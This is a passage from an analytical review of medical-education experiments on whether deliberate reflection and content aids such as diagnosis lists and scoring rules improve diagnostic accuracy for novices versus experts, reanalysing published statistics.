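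The residents revised only 60 of 745 diagnoses, or 8%. Of their first diagnoses, 309 were fully right and 436 were partly or completely wrong. They corrected 16 of the 436 and made 3 of the 309 worse. In the formula, these counts give *p* = 0.41, *c* = 0.04 and *b* = 0.01. The net gain was 13 correct diagnoses in 745, or just under two percentage points.

Corrections outnumbered backfires by five to one, so the residents were good at leaving right answers alone. They gained little because *c* was so low. They revised only 28 of the 158 completely wrong diagnoses (18%), and at least half of those 28 must still have scored zero, since the replacements averaged 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 2, for a total of 14 points. Monteiro and colleagues nevertheless describe all 28 in their discussion as "revised correctly".

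Monteiro and colleagues conclude that residents who had the necessary knowledge got the case right the first time, while those who lacked it could not benefit from reflection. The results are consistent with this, but the study did not measure the residents' knowledge of the diseases. The residents also spent an average of only 17 seconds on the second look, compared with 97 seconds on the first, and half of them could then see only the patient's main complaint and photograph. Those who could reread the whole case revised more diagnoses, though not more accurately. The low *c* may therefore reflect the short second look as well as a lack of knowledge.

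Licensing exams provide much larger samples, because the computer records each change of answer. *Investigation of answer changes on the USMLE® Step 2 Clinical Knowledge examination* (Ouyang, Harik and colleagues, 2019) analysed 27,830 people's answers to an hour-long block of questions from an exam that American doctors must pass. On average, examinees went back to 16 questions and changed 1.4 answers. Those who scored well above the pass mark made 1.58 wrong-to-right changes for every right-to-wrong change, compared with 1.28 for those who failed.

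These ratios understate how much knowledge matters, because strong examinees have fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to lose. Multiplying each ratio by *p*/(1 − *p*) gives *c*/*b*. If the strong group had 80% of its first answers right and the failing group 60% (invented figures), *c*/*b* would be about 6.3 for the strong group and 1.9 for the failing group. When strong examinees changed a wrong answer, they also chose the right one more often, about two-thirds of the time compared with half the time in the failing group.

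Despite this, changing answers raised the strong group's score by only about 0.5 percentage points and the failing group's by 0.3. The strong group's larger gain fits the weak claim, while the failing group's gain seems to count against the strong claim. But people who fail this exam still have years of medical training, and a multiple-choice question is partly a content aid because it lists the right answer among the options. The examinees also weren't required to follow set steps, so the figures show how knowledge affects revisions in general, not what a reflection form would add.

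*Blink or Think* (Hess, Lipner and colleagues, 2014) found a similar pattern among 500 residents taking an American specialist exam. The residents changed their answers to 12% of the diagnosis questions, and changes from wrong to right were almost twice as likely as changes from right to wrong. But the residents chose which answers to change, so Hess and colleagues go too far when they take this as a sign that further reflection improves diagnosis, especially in complex cases. If examiners forced residents to reconsider answers they would have left alone, changes from right to wrong might become more common.

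### What returning to the case adds

*Think Twice* (Mamede, Hautz and colleagues, 2020) tested a longer second look, which every participant took. The researchers recruited 167 physicians in Bern who had just taken the Swiss specialist exam in internal medicine and had practised for about five years on average. After diagnosing each of eight difficult cases, the physicians went back to it before giving a final diagnosis. They were randomly assigned to look again without instructions, to write down findings for their initial diagnosis, to write down findings against it, or to write down both.

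| Task on the second look | First score | Final score | Seconds spent on second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 0.21 | 0.23 | 79 |
| Findings for | 0.24 | 0.31 | 108 |
| Findings against | 0.22 | 0.26 | 117 |
| Both | 0.19 | 0.25 | 129 |

Across all four groups, the average score rose from 0.22 to 0.26, a significant improvement. This is a gain of about four percentage points, which Mamede and colleagues describe as 22% relative to the first score. Physicians who looked only for supporting evidence gained the most, although the researchers had expected a search for contrary evidence to help most. The gains did not differ significantly between the groups, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the particular steps mattered.

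It also had no group that gave a second answer without rereading the case, so one might ask whether a second try was enough by itself. The experiment with skin lesions suggests not. The control students of Costa Filho and colleagues did a crossword between their two answers, and their accuracy fell by two percentage points. Rereading may well have helped the Swiss physicians, but the improvement is weak evidence that they revised with good judgement. With about 22% of first answers right, *c*/*b* only has to exceed 0.28. They could have been three times as likely to spoil a right answer as to correct a wrong one and still have come out ahead. (This is approximate, because the scores include half marks for partly correct diagnoses.)

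Mamede and colleagues think the gain was small because their physicians didn't have to name other diagnoses and test them against the case. This is an important part of deliberate reflection and takes five to seven minutes in the full procedure. They may be right, but Lambe's students did name and test alternatives and gained nothing. The extra steps may help only people who know enough to choose between the alternatives. Comparing the two experiments can't settle this, because the physicians and the students diagnosed different cases.

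The order of the steps also seems to matter. Mamede and Schmidt (2017), in *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis*, reviewed 31 empirical studies and found that reflection helped most when people used it to check a first diagnosis against the evidence in the case, and less when they used it to come up with the diagnosis. In two of the studies, students who listed the features of an electrocardiogram (a trace of the heart's electrical activity) before diagnosing were no more accurate than those who diagnosed by resemblance to earlier examples. Students who diagnosed by resemblance and then checked their diagnosis against a list of features were more accurate than either group. Those who began with the features had picked out more features that pointed to a wrong diagnosis. A first diagnosis apparently gives people something to look for, even if it is wrong.

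### Whether people doubt the right answers

Few doctors have time to give every case a second look, so they need to be able to tell which cases need one. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* calls this ability metacognitive sensitivity and distinguishes it from a general tendency to be confident. A doctor who is too confident about everything can still choose well which cases to recheck if she is less confident about the ones she got wrong.

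Monteiro's residents had some ability to recognize their own errors. The diagnoses they revised had initially scored an average of 0.64 out of 2, compared with 1.25 for those they kept. But they did not revise most of their errors, including 130 of the 158 diagnoses that were completely wrong.

Confidence seems to be least useful on hard cases. The Brazilian students in the skin-lesion experiment got 69% of the easier pictures right and 20% of the harder ones, yet their average confidence fell only from 68% to 56%. At the end they estimated how many lesions they had diagnosed correctly, and these estimates weren't significantly related to their scores. On the harder pictures, the students who had reflected were as overconfident as those who had done the crossword. *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* reports a similar mismatch. About 70% of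 participants were right about the easiest case and 35% about the hardest, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale.

Costa Filho and colleagues suggest that calibration depends on knowledge. This is plausible, since a student who doesn't know that a mole with an irregular border may be a melanoma has no reason to doubt his diagnosis of a harmless mole. If they are right, knowledge also affects the value of a second look by helping people decide when to take it.

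Choosing which cases to reconsider could turn an expert's loss into a gain. The invented expert with 95% of her first answers right lost accuracy when she reconsidered every case. Suppose she reconsiders only the tenth of cases she is unsure about, and all her errors are among them. Half of her first answers to those cases are then wrong. With the same *c* and *b*, she gains 1.4 percentage points overall instead of losing 0.4. Even if she spoiled a fifth of her right answers to the doubtful cases, she would still gain half a point. A novice who is almost as confident when he is wrong as when he is right can't sort his cases this way, and would need someone else to tell him which ones to reconsider.

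## Experiments that gave doctors and students the same procedure

The most direct test of the strong claim is to have experts and novices follow the same steps on the same cases. Mamede, Schmidt and colleagues (2010) did this with doctors and medical students in *Conscious thought beats deliberation without attention in diagnostic decision-making*. They concluded that consciously thinking through a complex case helps experts but not novices. In a 2012 reanalysis, the source of the pravastatin example, members of the team broke the diagnoses down by type of error to find out which errors reflection had removed.

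### Thirty-four residents and fifty students

The doctors were 34 internal medicine residents at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam. The students were 50 fourth-years at the same university who had not yet begun their clinical placements. Everyone diagnosed 12 written cases based on real patients with confirmed diagnoses, using each of three methods on four cases.

For four of the cases, participants wrote down the most likely diagnosis as quickly as they could. To keep them quick, the researchers gave them a word puzzle with each case and told them they would have enough time for it only if they diagnosed quickly. For another four, participants followed a version of deliberate reflection. For the remaining four, they turned their attention to something else before giving a diagnosis, which the researchers called deliberation without attention. Participants had eight minutes per case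 in every condition, including time for the puzzle. Different participants diagnosed different cases in each way, so the researchers could compare each person's quick and reflective diagnoses without showing anyone the same case twice.

For the reanalysis, Mamede and colleagues left out the distracted condition and asked five internists, each with more than 15 years of experience, to sort the diagnoses into correct, plausible but incorrect, and entirely incorrect. The internists did not know how participants had reached the diagnoses. For a patient with pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas), for example, they accepted a bile duct infection as plausible but not a stomach ulcer. They then divided the entirely incorrect diagnoses by whether a distracting feature in the case could have triggered them.

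| Diagnosis | Residents, quick | Residents, reflective | Students, quick | Students, reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 43% | 52% | 24% | 25% |
| Plausible but incorrect | 18% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Entirely incorrect, triggered by a distracting feature | 21% | 12% | 24% | 22% |
| Entirely incorrect, other causes | 18% | 15% | 30% | 33% |

The residents made more correct diagnoses and fewer errors triggered by distracting features when they reflected. Both changes were statistically significant, but none of the changes among the students was. The difference between the groups is clearer when plausible diagnoses get credit. The residents made 53 entirely incorrect diagnoses when they were quick and 36 when they reflected, while the students made 108 either way.

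Mamede and colleagues infer that reflection can help a doctor overcome a distracting feature only when the doctor knows enough to recognise which findings distinguish between the possible diagnoses. This is close to the strong claim, and the table looks like good evidence for it.

### Whether the two groups really differed

The inference about knowledge depends on whether the procedure's effect differed between residents and students. In the reanalysis, Mamede and colleagues tested each group separately but didn't test this interaction, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

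The published means and significance tests allow a rough estimate of whether residents gained more from reflection than students did. Residents' diagnostic accuracy was 9.6 percentage points higher when they reflected, with a margin of error of about eight points. Students' accuracy was 1.5 points higher, with a margin of about ten. The residents' gain was eight points larger, but the margin of error on that difference is about 13 points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The result is similar for errors triggered by distracting features, which fell by 9.6 points among residents and two among students, a difference of nearly eight points with a margin of about 11.

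If reflection added six points to everyone's accuracy, an experiment of this size would still show a significant gain among the residents but not among the students about a quarter of the time. The experiment would have needed around 400 participants, instead of 84, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of eight points between the groups.

The residents had fewer errors to remove than the students, so comparing percentage points may be unfair to them. With reflection, the residents made 17% fewer errors and the students 2% fewer. This contrast is a little stronger, but it too could easily be due to chance.

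The results therefore give some support to the weak claim but don't establish it. They are less informative about the strong claim. The finding that students "did not benefit" doesn't show that they can't, because the results are compatible with anything from a loss of eight points among the students to a gain of 11, which would be larger than the residents' gain.

### What else separated the groups

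Even if the interaction were reliable, knowledge might not have caused it. The residents were 29 years old on average and the students 24. The residents had also spent years examining patients, which the students had not started doing. That experience teaches doctors more about the diseases, but it also gets them used to weighing one diagnosis against another. The experiment did not include a knowledge test that could separate these two effects.

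The researchers had used all the cases in earlier studies with residents, so the cases suited doctors at that level. Most were too hard for the students, who got only about a quarter right. This makes the experiment a fair test of whether reflection can make up for missing knowledge. It doesn't show whether reflection helps students on cases they find challenging but manageable.

The Rotterdam experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the steps from the effect of having time to read the case properly. When the residents weren't reflecting, they were hurrying, because the researchers had asked for speed and given them a puzzle to do next. In the *Think Twice* experiment with Swiss physicians, the gain from returning to a case didn't depend significantly on which findings the physicians had to write down, or on whether they had to write any. Some of the residents' improvement may likewise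 have come from spending more time on the case. A third group, told to spend eight minutes on the case however they liked, would have helped to settle this.

Finally, although the subtitle of the 2010 article is "At least when you are an expert", these residents were trainees, not experts in the ordinary sense, and they got fewer than half of the cases right when they worked quickly. Mamede and colleagues acknowledge the residents' limited experience but suspect that older doctors would be more vulnerable to distracting features, because doctors rely more on pattern recognition and find it harder to revise a wrong diagnosis as they gain experience. If so, reflection would have more errors to correct in older doctors. But specialists may also recognise the right disease so often that there is little to correct. Both are reasonable guesses, and an experiment on residents and students can't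 show which is right.

### Students who did better after a distraction

The 2010 article, unlike the reanalysis, also separated simple cases from complex ones. The doctors did better with conscious thought on complex cases, but how they reasoned made no difference on simple ones. The students did better only when they diagnosed simple cases after being distracted.

Mamede and colleagues credit the students' gain to distraction rather than reflection, though both conditions delayed the diagnosis. They report that conscious thought did not improve students' diagnoses of simple or complex cases. If reflection had helped students on simple cases and doctors on complex ones, that would be strong evidence that people benefit from reflection whenever a case is within their knowledge but not obvious to them. It would also count against the idea that students are too inexperienced to use the procedure.

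The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues had proposed that a distraction can help because the mind keeps working on the problem unconsciously, without the limits that working memory places on conscious thought. If so, a distraction should help most with complex decisions. But it helped the students on the simple cases, which doesn't fit the theory well.

The apparent effect of distraction may not have been real. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks, 2015) combined 17 comparisons from four studies of clinicians and students, including figures that Mamede supplied from the 2010 experiment. Each compared diagnoses or prognoses made after a distraction with those made immediately or after conscious thought. Overall, distraction made no significant difference.

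Vadillo and colleagues checked whether five factors, including expertise, case complexity and the type of distracting task, explained why the studies disagreed. Only expertise was statistically significant (p = 0.017). Distraction, which kept people from attending to the problem, seemed to make experts slightly worse, by 0.14 standard deviations, and novices slightly better, by 0.24.

This is a direct test of an interaction, and the result is in the direction the weak claim predicts, but it isn't persuasive on its own. Neither effect differed significantly from zero in its own group, and when five factors are checked, there is a good chance that one will look significant by accident. A common correction for five tests would require a p-value below 0.01. The comparisons also overlap, since several came from the same participants. Most importantly, distraction was often compared with answering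 immediately, and only the 2010 experiment had participants list evidence for and against each diagnosis, so the result is more about attention to a case in general than about structured reasoning.

### Hard for the judge but within reach

A more careful claim about expertise is that reflection helps when a case is hard for the person diagnosing it but still within their knowledge. This fits the earlier point that specialists diagnosing routine cases and beginners diagnosing obscure ones have little to gain.

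This reading explains why the doctors in the 2010 experiment gained on complex cases but not on simple ones, and why the students gained nothing on complex ones. It also implies that seniority matters only because it changes which cases are within a person's knowledge. The students' results on simple cases are harder to explain. If those cases were within their knowledge, reflection should have helped with at least some of them, and there is no sign that it did. The cases were chosen for residents, so they may well have been too hard for students even though the researchers called them simple. But if cases can be judged too hard after the results are known, the reading can easily be made to fit any result.

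The dermatology experiment by Costa Filho and colleagues is a better test of the missing combination, in which students work on cases within their reach. The participants were final-year students at a Brazilian medical school who had seen patients with skin diseases in their fourth year and during a family medicine placement. They rated their knowledge of the diseases at about 3.5 out of 5. They had 30 seconds to diagnose each of 12 pictures, and then three and a half minutes either to reflect by weighing two alternatives or to do the crossword.

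Students who reflected became 3.8 percentage points more accurate between their first and final diagnoses, while control students became 2.1 points less accurate. The difference of almost six points was statistically significant, with a margin of error of nearly five. Comparing these changes is fairer than comparing final scores, because the reflection group was already more accurate at the first diagnosis.

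Costa Filho and colleagues also divided the pictures into the six that students found easiest and the six they found hardest. On the easier pictures, students who reflected ended with 77% correct, against 60% in the control group. On the harder ones, the scores were 23% and 17%, a difference that was not statistically significant. One would expect this if reflection helps students only with diseases they know. But these final scores include the head start, and the published results don't show how much of it came from the easy pictures and how much from the hard ones.

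Another reason for caution is that the researchers allocated six whole placement groups alternately to reflection and to the control condition, instead of randomizing students individually. Students on the same placement see the same kinds of patients, so one group could have known more about rashes than another. Subtracting the first score from the final one does not fully solve this problem, because students who know more may also be better at correcting their mistakes.

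Still, the result counts against the view that students can't benefit from reflection. It is consistent with the strong claim as defined here, which is about relevant knowledge, not rank. A sixth-year student who has seen psoriasis and ringworm in the clinic has some relevant knowledge to use when reflecting.

One test of this interpretation is whether it can predict who will gain from reflecting. The simplest measure of how hard a case is for someone is how often similar people get it right without reflecting. By that measure, four of the groups that reflected faced cases of about the same difficulty.

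| Group | Correct without reflection | Correct with reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam residents | 43% | 52% |
| Brazilian final-year students, skin lesions | 46% | 50% |
| Irish students, short form | 49% | 42% |
| Irish students, long form | 45% | 41% |

Lambe and colleagues, who studied the Irish students, suggest that their cases may have been too hard for the participants. Yet these students began with at least as many right answers as the Rotterdam residents, who improved. The residents' two figures come from different cases, whereas the other groups' figures compare first and final answers to the same cases. Even so, initial accuracy clearly doesn't predict who will benefit. Two groups can both be right 45% of the time for different reasons. One may know most of the diseases but have misread half of the cases, while the other may know half of the diseases well and the rest hardly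 at all. Reflection could help the first group a great deal and the second very little.

Testing this reading therefore requires a measure of what people know about each disease, taken separately from their diagnoses. None of these experiments had one, apart from the Brazilian students' ratings of themselves. Until researchers combine such a measure with a reflection procedure, they will mostly be inferring whether a case was within the judge's knowledge from who gained.

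### Doctors with long experience

Few experiments have tested structured reasoning on undisputed experts. In *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses*, Bass, Geddes and colleagues (2013) recruited doctors in Calgary and Glasgow, nine of them kidney specialists with more than ten years of experience and six residents training in the specialty. For each of ten patients, the doctors gave a first diagnosis from basic information such as age, main complaint and clinical setting. They then analysed the rest of the case in one of two ways and gave a final diagnosis.

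The specialists' accuracy rose from 31% to 66% and the residents' from 40% to 70%. Together they corrected about half of their wrong first diagnoses and changed only about two of the 52 right ones to wrong ones. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, by contrast, residents corrected only 4% of their errors on a second look.

The likely reason is that the doctors in the kidney study learned more about the patient between their two answers. They based the first diagnosis on a few lines of information and the final one on the whole case. Any competent specialist should do better with the full case, even without a prescribed way of analysing it. Bass and colleagues had no group that received the extra information without the reasoning instructions, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the analysis. For the same reason, the near-equal gains of specialists and residents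 don't show whether expertise affects how much structured reasoning helps.

The comparison between the two methods is more useful, because participants had the same information with both. The first method was modelled on deliberate reflection, with its lists of diagnoses and findings. In the second, participants drew a diagram of the possible causes of the patient's problem and used it to work towards a diagnosis. A diagram for kidney failure might branch into poor blood supply, damage to the kidney itself and blocked drainage.

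The residents did much better with the diagram. The reported odds ratio of 5.7 corresponds to about 26 correct diagnoses out of 30, against 16 out of 30 with the lists. The specialists did no better with the diagram than with the lists, and the interaction between experience and method was significant. However, the specialists skipped the diagram 70% of the times they should have drawn it, while the residents almost always complied. The estimates are also very imprecise because there were only six residents, whose true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 20.

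If the finding holds up, different procedures might suit different levels of knowledge, and one procedure's failure among students would not show that all structured reasoning fails them. Both methods guide the doctor's reasoning and rely on what she already knows. But a diagram makes a resident organize her knowledge by cause before she commits to particular diseases, which may help her recall ones she would otherwise miss.

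*Comparing diagnostic performance and the utility of clinical vignette-based assessment* reports a much larger trial, in which Ilgen, Bowen and colleagues tested 393 medical students, trainee doctors and faculty physicians in 2011 and 2012. They randomly assigned participants either to trust their sense of familiarity with a case or to carry out a directed search for the diagnosis, using cases from the same collection as Mamede and Schmidt. The directed search had no overall effect on accuracy.

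Opposite effects can cancel out in an average, so this doesn't rule out an interaction. But if the trainees and faculty had gained as much as the Rotterdam residents and the students had gained nothing, the overall average would have risen by several points, unless students made up most of the sample. A trial of this size would probably have detected that rise. The result therefore makes a large benefit for everyone with some clinical experience unlikely.

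The directed search asked participants for additional diagnoses but, unlike deliberate reflection, did not explicitly require them to consider which findings supported each one. That step may be what matters, and Mamede and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the small gain among the Swiss physicians. The explanation is less convincing because adding the step did not reliably produce a gain among the Irish students.

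### Thinking without set steps

Two other experiments on experienced doctors are less relevant than they may seem. *Conscious versus unconscious thinking in the medical domain* (Bonke, Zietse and colleagues, 2014) compared 86 experienced physicians with 57 medical students. Participants read statements about four invented patients, each shown for eight seconds, and estimated each patient's chance of surviving for five years. Before answering, they either thought about the patients or solved anagrams.

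The physicians gave better estimates than the students. Conscious thought was no better than distraction, and there was no significant interaction between expertise and type of thinking. The experiment had more participants than the 2012 reanalysis and, unlike it, included physicians with real seniority. But nobody had to list alternatives, look for contrary evidence or find a diagnosis. The researchers scored participants on how well they ranked the patients by their favourable and unfavourable signs. A rough tally is enough to do this well, and there is no misleading first impression for reflection to overturn. The finding is weak evidence against the idea that experts benefit from thinking longer, and barely evidence about the reflection form.

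According to Vadillo and colleagues, family physicians in *Can medical diagnosis benefit from "unconscious thought"?* (2015) diagnosed three difficult cases immediately, after a distracting memory task, or after thinking for as long as they needed. The three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, although there was plenty of room for improvement: average accuracy was 18% on one case, 21% on another and 42% on the third.

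These were practising doctors working on hard cases, so if thinking longer were enough to help experienced people, it should have helped here. The null result could mean that the doctors lacked the knowledge to solve the cases, that unguided thought doesn't make doctors question a first impression, or that the experiment was too small to detect a modest gain. If the second explanation is right, set steps could still work where free deliberation fails. Studies of "conscious thought" and studies of deliberate reflection would then not be interchangeable, although reviewers often need to combine them to have enough data.

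### The pooled effect

The individual experiments are small and varied, so a combined estimate should be more reliable. In *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, Staal, Hooftman, Gunput and colleagues (2022) searched for controlled experiments on tools meant to improve clinical reasoning during diagnosis. They found 29 studies with 2,732 participants, both students and qualified professionals.

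The results varied much more than chance would explain. A good part of this variation disappeared when the researchers removed three studies in which participants had trained with the tool before the test. In the remaining 26 studies, the tools improved accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29). In the Brazilian experiment, where students' scores had a standard deviation of 12 to 15 percentage points, an effect of that size would be a gain of about three points.

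Structured reasoning probably has a real but small benefit on average. In the 2010 experiment, the residents' gain was about 0.4 standard deviations and the students' was less than 0.1, so the pooled estimate lies between the two. The residents' gain of nine or ten points is therefore not a good guide to what doctors can typically expect from a reasoning tool.

Staal and colleagues found no significant differences between subgroups and no factor associated with larger improvements. These results are consistent with structure helping everyone about equally, but they could also hide differences between novices and experts. The analysis covers any tool meant to improve clinical reasoning, so it is broader than deliberate reflection and may include content aids such as lists of diagnoses. If content aids help novices most and process aids help experts most, combining them would hide both patterns.

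Even if the weak claim is true, studies of students and studies of doctors are also likely to find similar gains because researchers usually pick cases that suit their participants. The Brazilian team, for example, tested its pictures beforehand and replaced one that no student could diagnose and one that every student got right. If student studies use cases that students can partly solve, and resident studies use cases that residents can partly solve, then both groups know about the same amount relative to their cases, and the weak claim would predict similar gains. Comparing separate studies by participants' rank therefore removes much of the variation in relevant knowledge that the comparison was supposed to detect.

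## What happens when the missing knowledge is supplied

If novices don't benefit from structured reasoning because they lack knowledge, then supplying that knowledge should produce the gain that a process aid alone does not. This is hard to test because an aid containing enough knowledge also contains the answer, and a student who copies a diagnosis from a page hasn't shown that he lacked only facts. It therefore matters how much of the answer an aid supplies. Some aids only name the possible diseases, while a scoring rule leaves the user almost nothing to judge.

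### A list of possible diagnoses

In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) compared a list of diseases with an aid that covered only the diagnostic process. Ninety fourth-year medical students in Berlin each diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. For each patient, the students watched a 30-second video, chose from 30 tests such as a chest X-ray, interpreted the results and typed in a diagnosis.

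The researchers randomly assigned students to three groups. The control group received no extra instructions. The second group had to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them before deciding. The third group received the second group's instructions plus a list of 17 diseases that can cause breathlessness. The list contained the right diagnosis for only three of the six patients, and the researchers warned students that it might be incomplete.

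| Aid | Right diagnosis among those written down | Final diagnosis right | Average confidence (10 to 100) | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not recorded | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Instruction to list and rank | 69% | 53% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| Instruction plus a list with the right diagnosis | 89% | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
| Instruction plus a list without it | 66% | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

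The instruction alone made no significant difference to accuracy. Adding a list that contained the right diagnosis raised accuracy from 53% to 75%. Both groups had the same instruction, so the names on the list must account for the gain.

But the list gave only the names of diseases, without the signs of each, and picking from it at random would give the right diagnosis about 6% of the time. The students must already have known a good deal about diseases they had failed to think of. This fits the idea that novices often have knowledge they don't recall, and telling them to think of alternatives may not be enough to bring it to mind.

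Students with only the instruction chose the right diagnosis in about 77% of the cases in which they had written it down. If students with the helpful list had chosen equally well from their own notes, they would have got about 68% of cases right. By this rough estimate, about 15 of the 22 points came from thinking of the right disease more often, and the other seven from choosing better.

In Lambe's experiment, by contrast, the Irish students often wrote down the right disease and then failed to choose it. The cases may explain the difference. Kämmer and colleagues used typical presentations, and a student who thinks of pneumonia can usually see that a typical case fits. In less typical cases, the name of a disease is less helpful to a student who doesn't know how it differs from similar diseases.

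Other experiments support the same conclusion. Shimizu, Matsumoto and Tokuda (2013) tested two checklists. One asked general questions about bias, such as whether the user had considered the flaws of quick thinking, and the other listed 25 possible diagnoses for the case. The list of diagnoses improved accuracy, but the bias checklist brought no significant benefit. According to Kämmer and colleagues, the list helped only in difficult cases, whereas the Berlin students improved on easier ones too. They also cite a trial in which Matthew Sibbald and colleagues compared a debiasing checklist with a knowledge-retrieval checklist for reading electrocardiograms. They see it as further support for the view that specific content helps junior doctors more than general advice about bias.

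Kämmer and colleagues gave all their students a 22-question test on the subject beforehand and used the scores to check that the groups were alike. They did not use them to examine whether students who knew more gained more or less from each aid. Their data are public, so someone could still do that analysis.

### What an incomplete list costs

When the list omitted the right diagnosis, students were right in 43% of cases, compared with 49% in the control group, a difference that chance could easily produce. More worryingly, they were about ten points more confident than the control group once the researchers allowed for case difficulty and whether the diagnosis was right. This increase was statistically significant. These students also spent longer on each case than any other group.

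Kämmer and colleagues' results suggest that a list of possible diagnoses can improve average accuracy even if it often omits the right one, although they question the overall benefit of such lists because no practical list can include every disease. Let *q* be the share of cases in which the list contains the right diagnosis. Average accuracy with the list is then 0.75*q* + 0.43(1 − *q*), which exceeds the control group's 0.49 once *q* is above about 0.19. Even if accuracy with an incomplete list were really 32%, the bottom of its margin of error, the list would only need to contain the right diagnosis about 40% of the time, which a sensible list of causes of breathlessness should easily do.

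Which patients are misdiagnosed matters as well as average accuracy. Lists tend to leave out rare diseases, so the losses would fall on patients whose illness doctors are already likely to miss. Bad content can also mislead experienced doctors. Kämmer and colleagues cite a study in which a computer's reading of an electrocardiogram made internists more accurate when it was correct and could make them less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations from AI systems, which are also content aids, carry the same risk.

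### A rule that does the weighing

A scoring rule supplies much more of the missing knowledge than a list does. The Centor score, for example, helps doctors estimate whether streptococcal bacteria are causing an adult's sore throat. The patient gets one point for each of four findings: a fever, swollen and tender glands at the front of the neck, pus on the tonsils, and no cough. A higher total means a streptococcal infection is more likely.

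The rule specifies which signs distinguish one diagnosis from another and how much weight each gets. The absence of a cough counts because the viruses that cause most sore throats often cause coughing too, but the user doesn't have to know this. A first-year student and a professor who see the same four signs will get the same total. If the student would otherwise have guessed, the student gains more from the rule than the professor does, as the rival claim predicts. The rule would be a counterexample to the strong claim, except that the claim covers only steps that add no knowledge, and the rule's steps add a great deal.

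The student still has to recognise pus on a tonsil, feel for the right glands, and know when not to use the score. A patient who is drooling and struggling to breathe may have epiglottitis, a swelling that can block the airway, and adding up the four points would waste time. His knowledge therefore still limits what he can do with the rule, but he needs far less of it than he would to fill in a blank reflection form.

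A checklist of criteria for mental disorders gives more guidance than a list of names but less than a scoring rule. *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists* reports that checklists can make therapists' diagnoses of written cases more accurate, mainly by preventing them from diagnosing disorders that patients do not have. But therapists with a checklist also more often gave no diagnosis when a disorder was present, and they were more confident in their decisions. The researchers suggest that future studies ask which criteria therapists thought the patient had failed to meet. This would help because a checklist can state a criterion without settling whether a particular patient meets it.

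### Two hours on jaundice or diarrhoea

Lists and rules supply knowledge while the doctor is deciding. *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* describes an attempt to teach it beforehand to 91 second-year internal medicine residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned the residents to spend two hours on cases of either diseases that cause jaundice (yellowing of the skin and eyes) or diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea.

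For each case, the residents gave a diagnosis, then filled in a reflection table that already named the alternative diagnoses and listed the discriminating features. Afterwards they compared their tables with ones completed by four expert internists and underlined the features they had missed.

A week later, the researchers tried to mislead the residents. The residents first read several cases with diagnoses attached and judged how likely each diagnosis was to be correct. For some residents, one of these cases was viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice, and for others it was inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea. In what the researchers presented as a separate study, everyone then diagnosed the same new cases. Three looked like hepatitis and three like inflammatory bowel disease, but all six were something else. A resident who had just seen hepatitis should be tempted to diagnose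 it again in the jaundice cases, but their diagnoses of the diarrhoea cases should be unaffected.

| Average score (0 to 1) | Had just seen a similar-looking disease | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Had trained on this set of diseases | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Had trained on the other set | 0.24 | 0.36 |

After seeing a similar-looking disease, residents who had trained on the relevant set scored 16 points higher (margin of error 11 points) than those who had not. They also gave the tempting wrong diagnosis half as often, an average of 0.30 times in three cases compared with 0.60.

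The researchers report that "immunised" and "non-immunised" residents differed only on the cases designed to mislead them. This result is easy to misread because every resident had trained on one set of diseases, and those labelled non-immunised had trained on the diseases for which they faced no bias. The table arranges the scores by training instead, and there training seems to help a little even without bias, by five points with a margin of about 12.

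The interaction that the researchers report (p = 0.02) is equivalent to a test of whether training helped on average across both columns, which it did by about ten points. The test of whether training helped more when residents faced bias is the one they report as the overall difference between the two groups of residents, and it was not significant (p = 0.17). The experiment is therefore good evidence that teaching people about particular diseases makes them better at diagnosing those diseases a week later, but weaker evidence that the teaching protects them specifically against bias.

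The results also help separate the effect of specific knowledge from that of experience. All the residents were in the same year of training, and the two groups rated their experience with the diseases almost equally (2.8 and 2.7 out of 5), yet two hours of learning about one set of diseases made a clear difference. This fits the Rotterdam experiment on availability bias, in which Mamede and colleagues found that more knowledgeable residents gave the tempting diagnosis less often than less knowledgeable ones (an average of 0.35 times in four cases, against 0.97). Unlike the Rotterdam experiment, the Brazilian one randomly assigned which diseases residents learned about.

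A general habit of checking can't explain why residents did better on the set of diseases they had studied, because it should have helped with both sets. The training used the reflection table, so it may have taught such a habit along with the facts and raised both sets of scores, but the experiment had no untrained group that could reveal this. A more serious possibility is that the training worked mainly as a reminder. A resident who had worked through a case of coeliac disease the week before might think of it sooner, without being any better at telling it from inflammatory bowel disease. The training would then have worked much like the Berlin list.

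### Why help for novices can hinder experts

Research on instruction gives a reason to expect content aids to help novices most. Psychologists such as Slava Kalyuga and John Sweller explain the expertise reversal effect by the limits of working memory, which can handle only a few items at once. A beginner solving a problem has to search for the next step while keeping the details in mind, which leaves little capacity for learning. A worked example shows each step, so the beginner does not have to search for it.

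A more advanced learner already has schemas, structures in long-term memory that let her treat many details as a single unit. An illness script is one kind of schema. She could solve the problem without a worked example, but if she has to study one, she must also reconcile it with what she knows. This takes up some of the working memory that the example was supposed to save.

This explanation is plausible but uncertain. Many of the experiments measure the load on working memory by asking people how hard they found the task, and it isn't clear how accurate their answers are. Boredom could also be why advanced learners do worse with worked examples.

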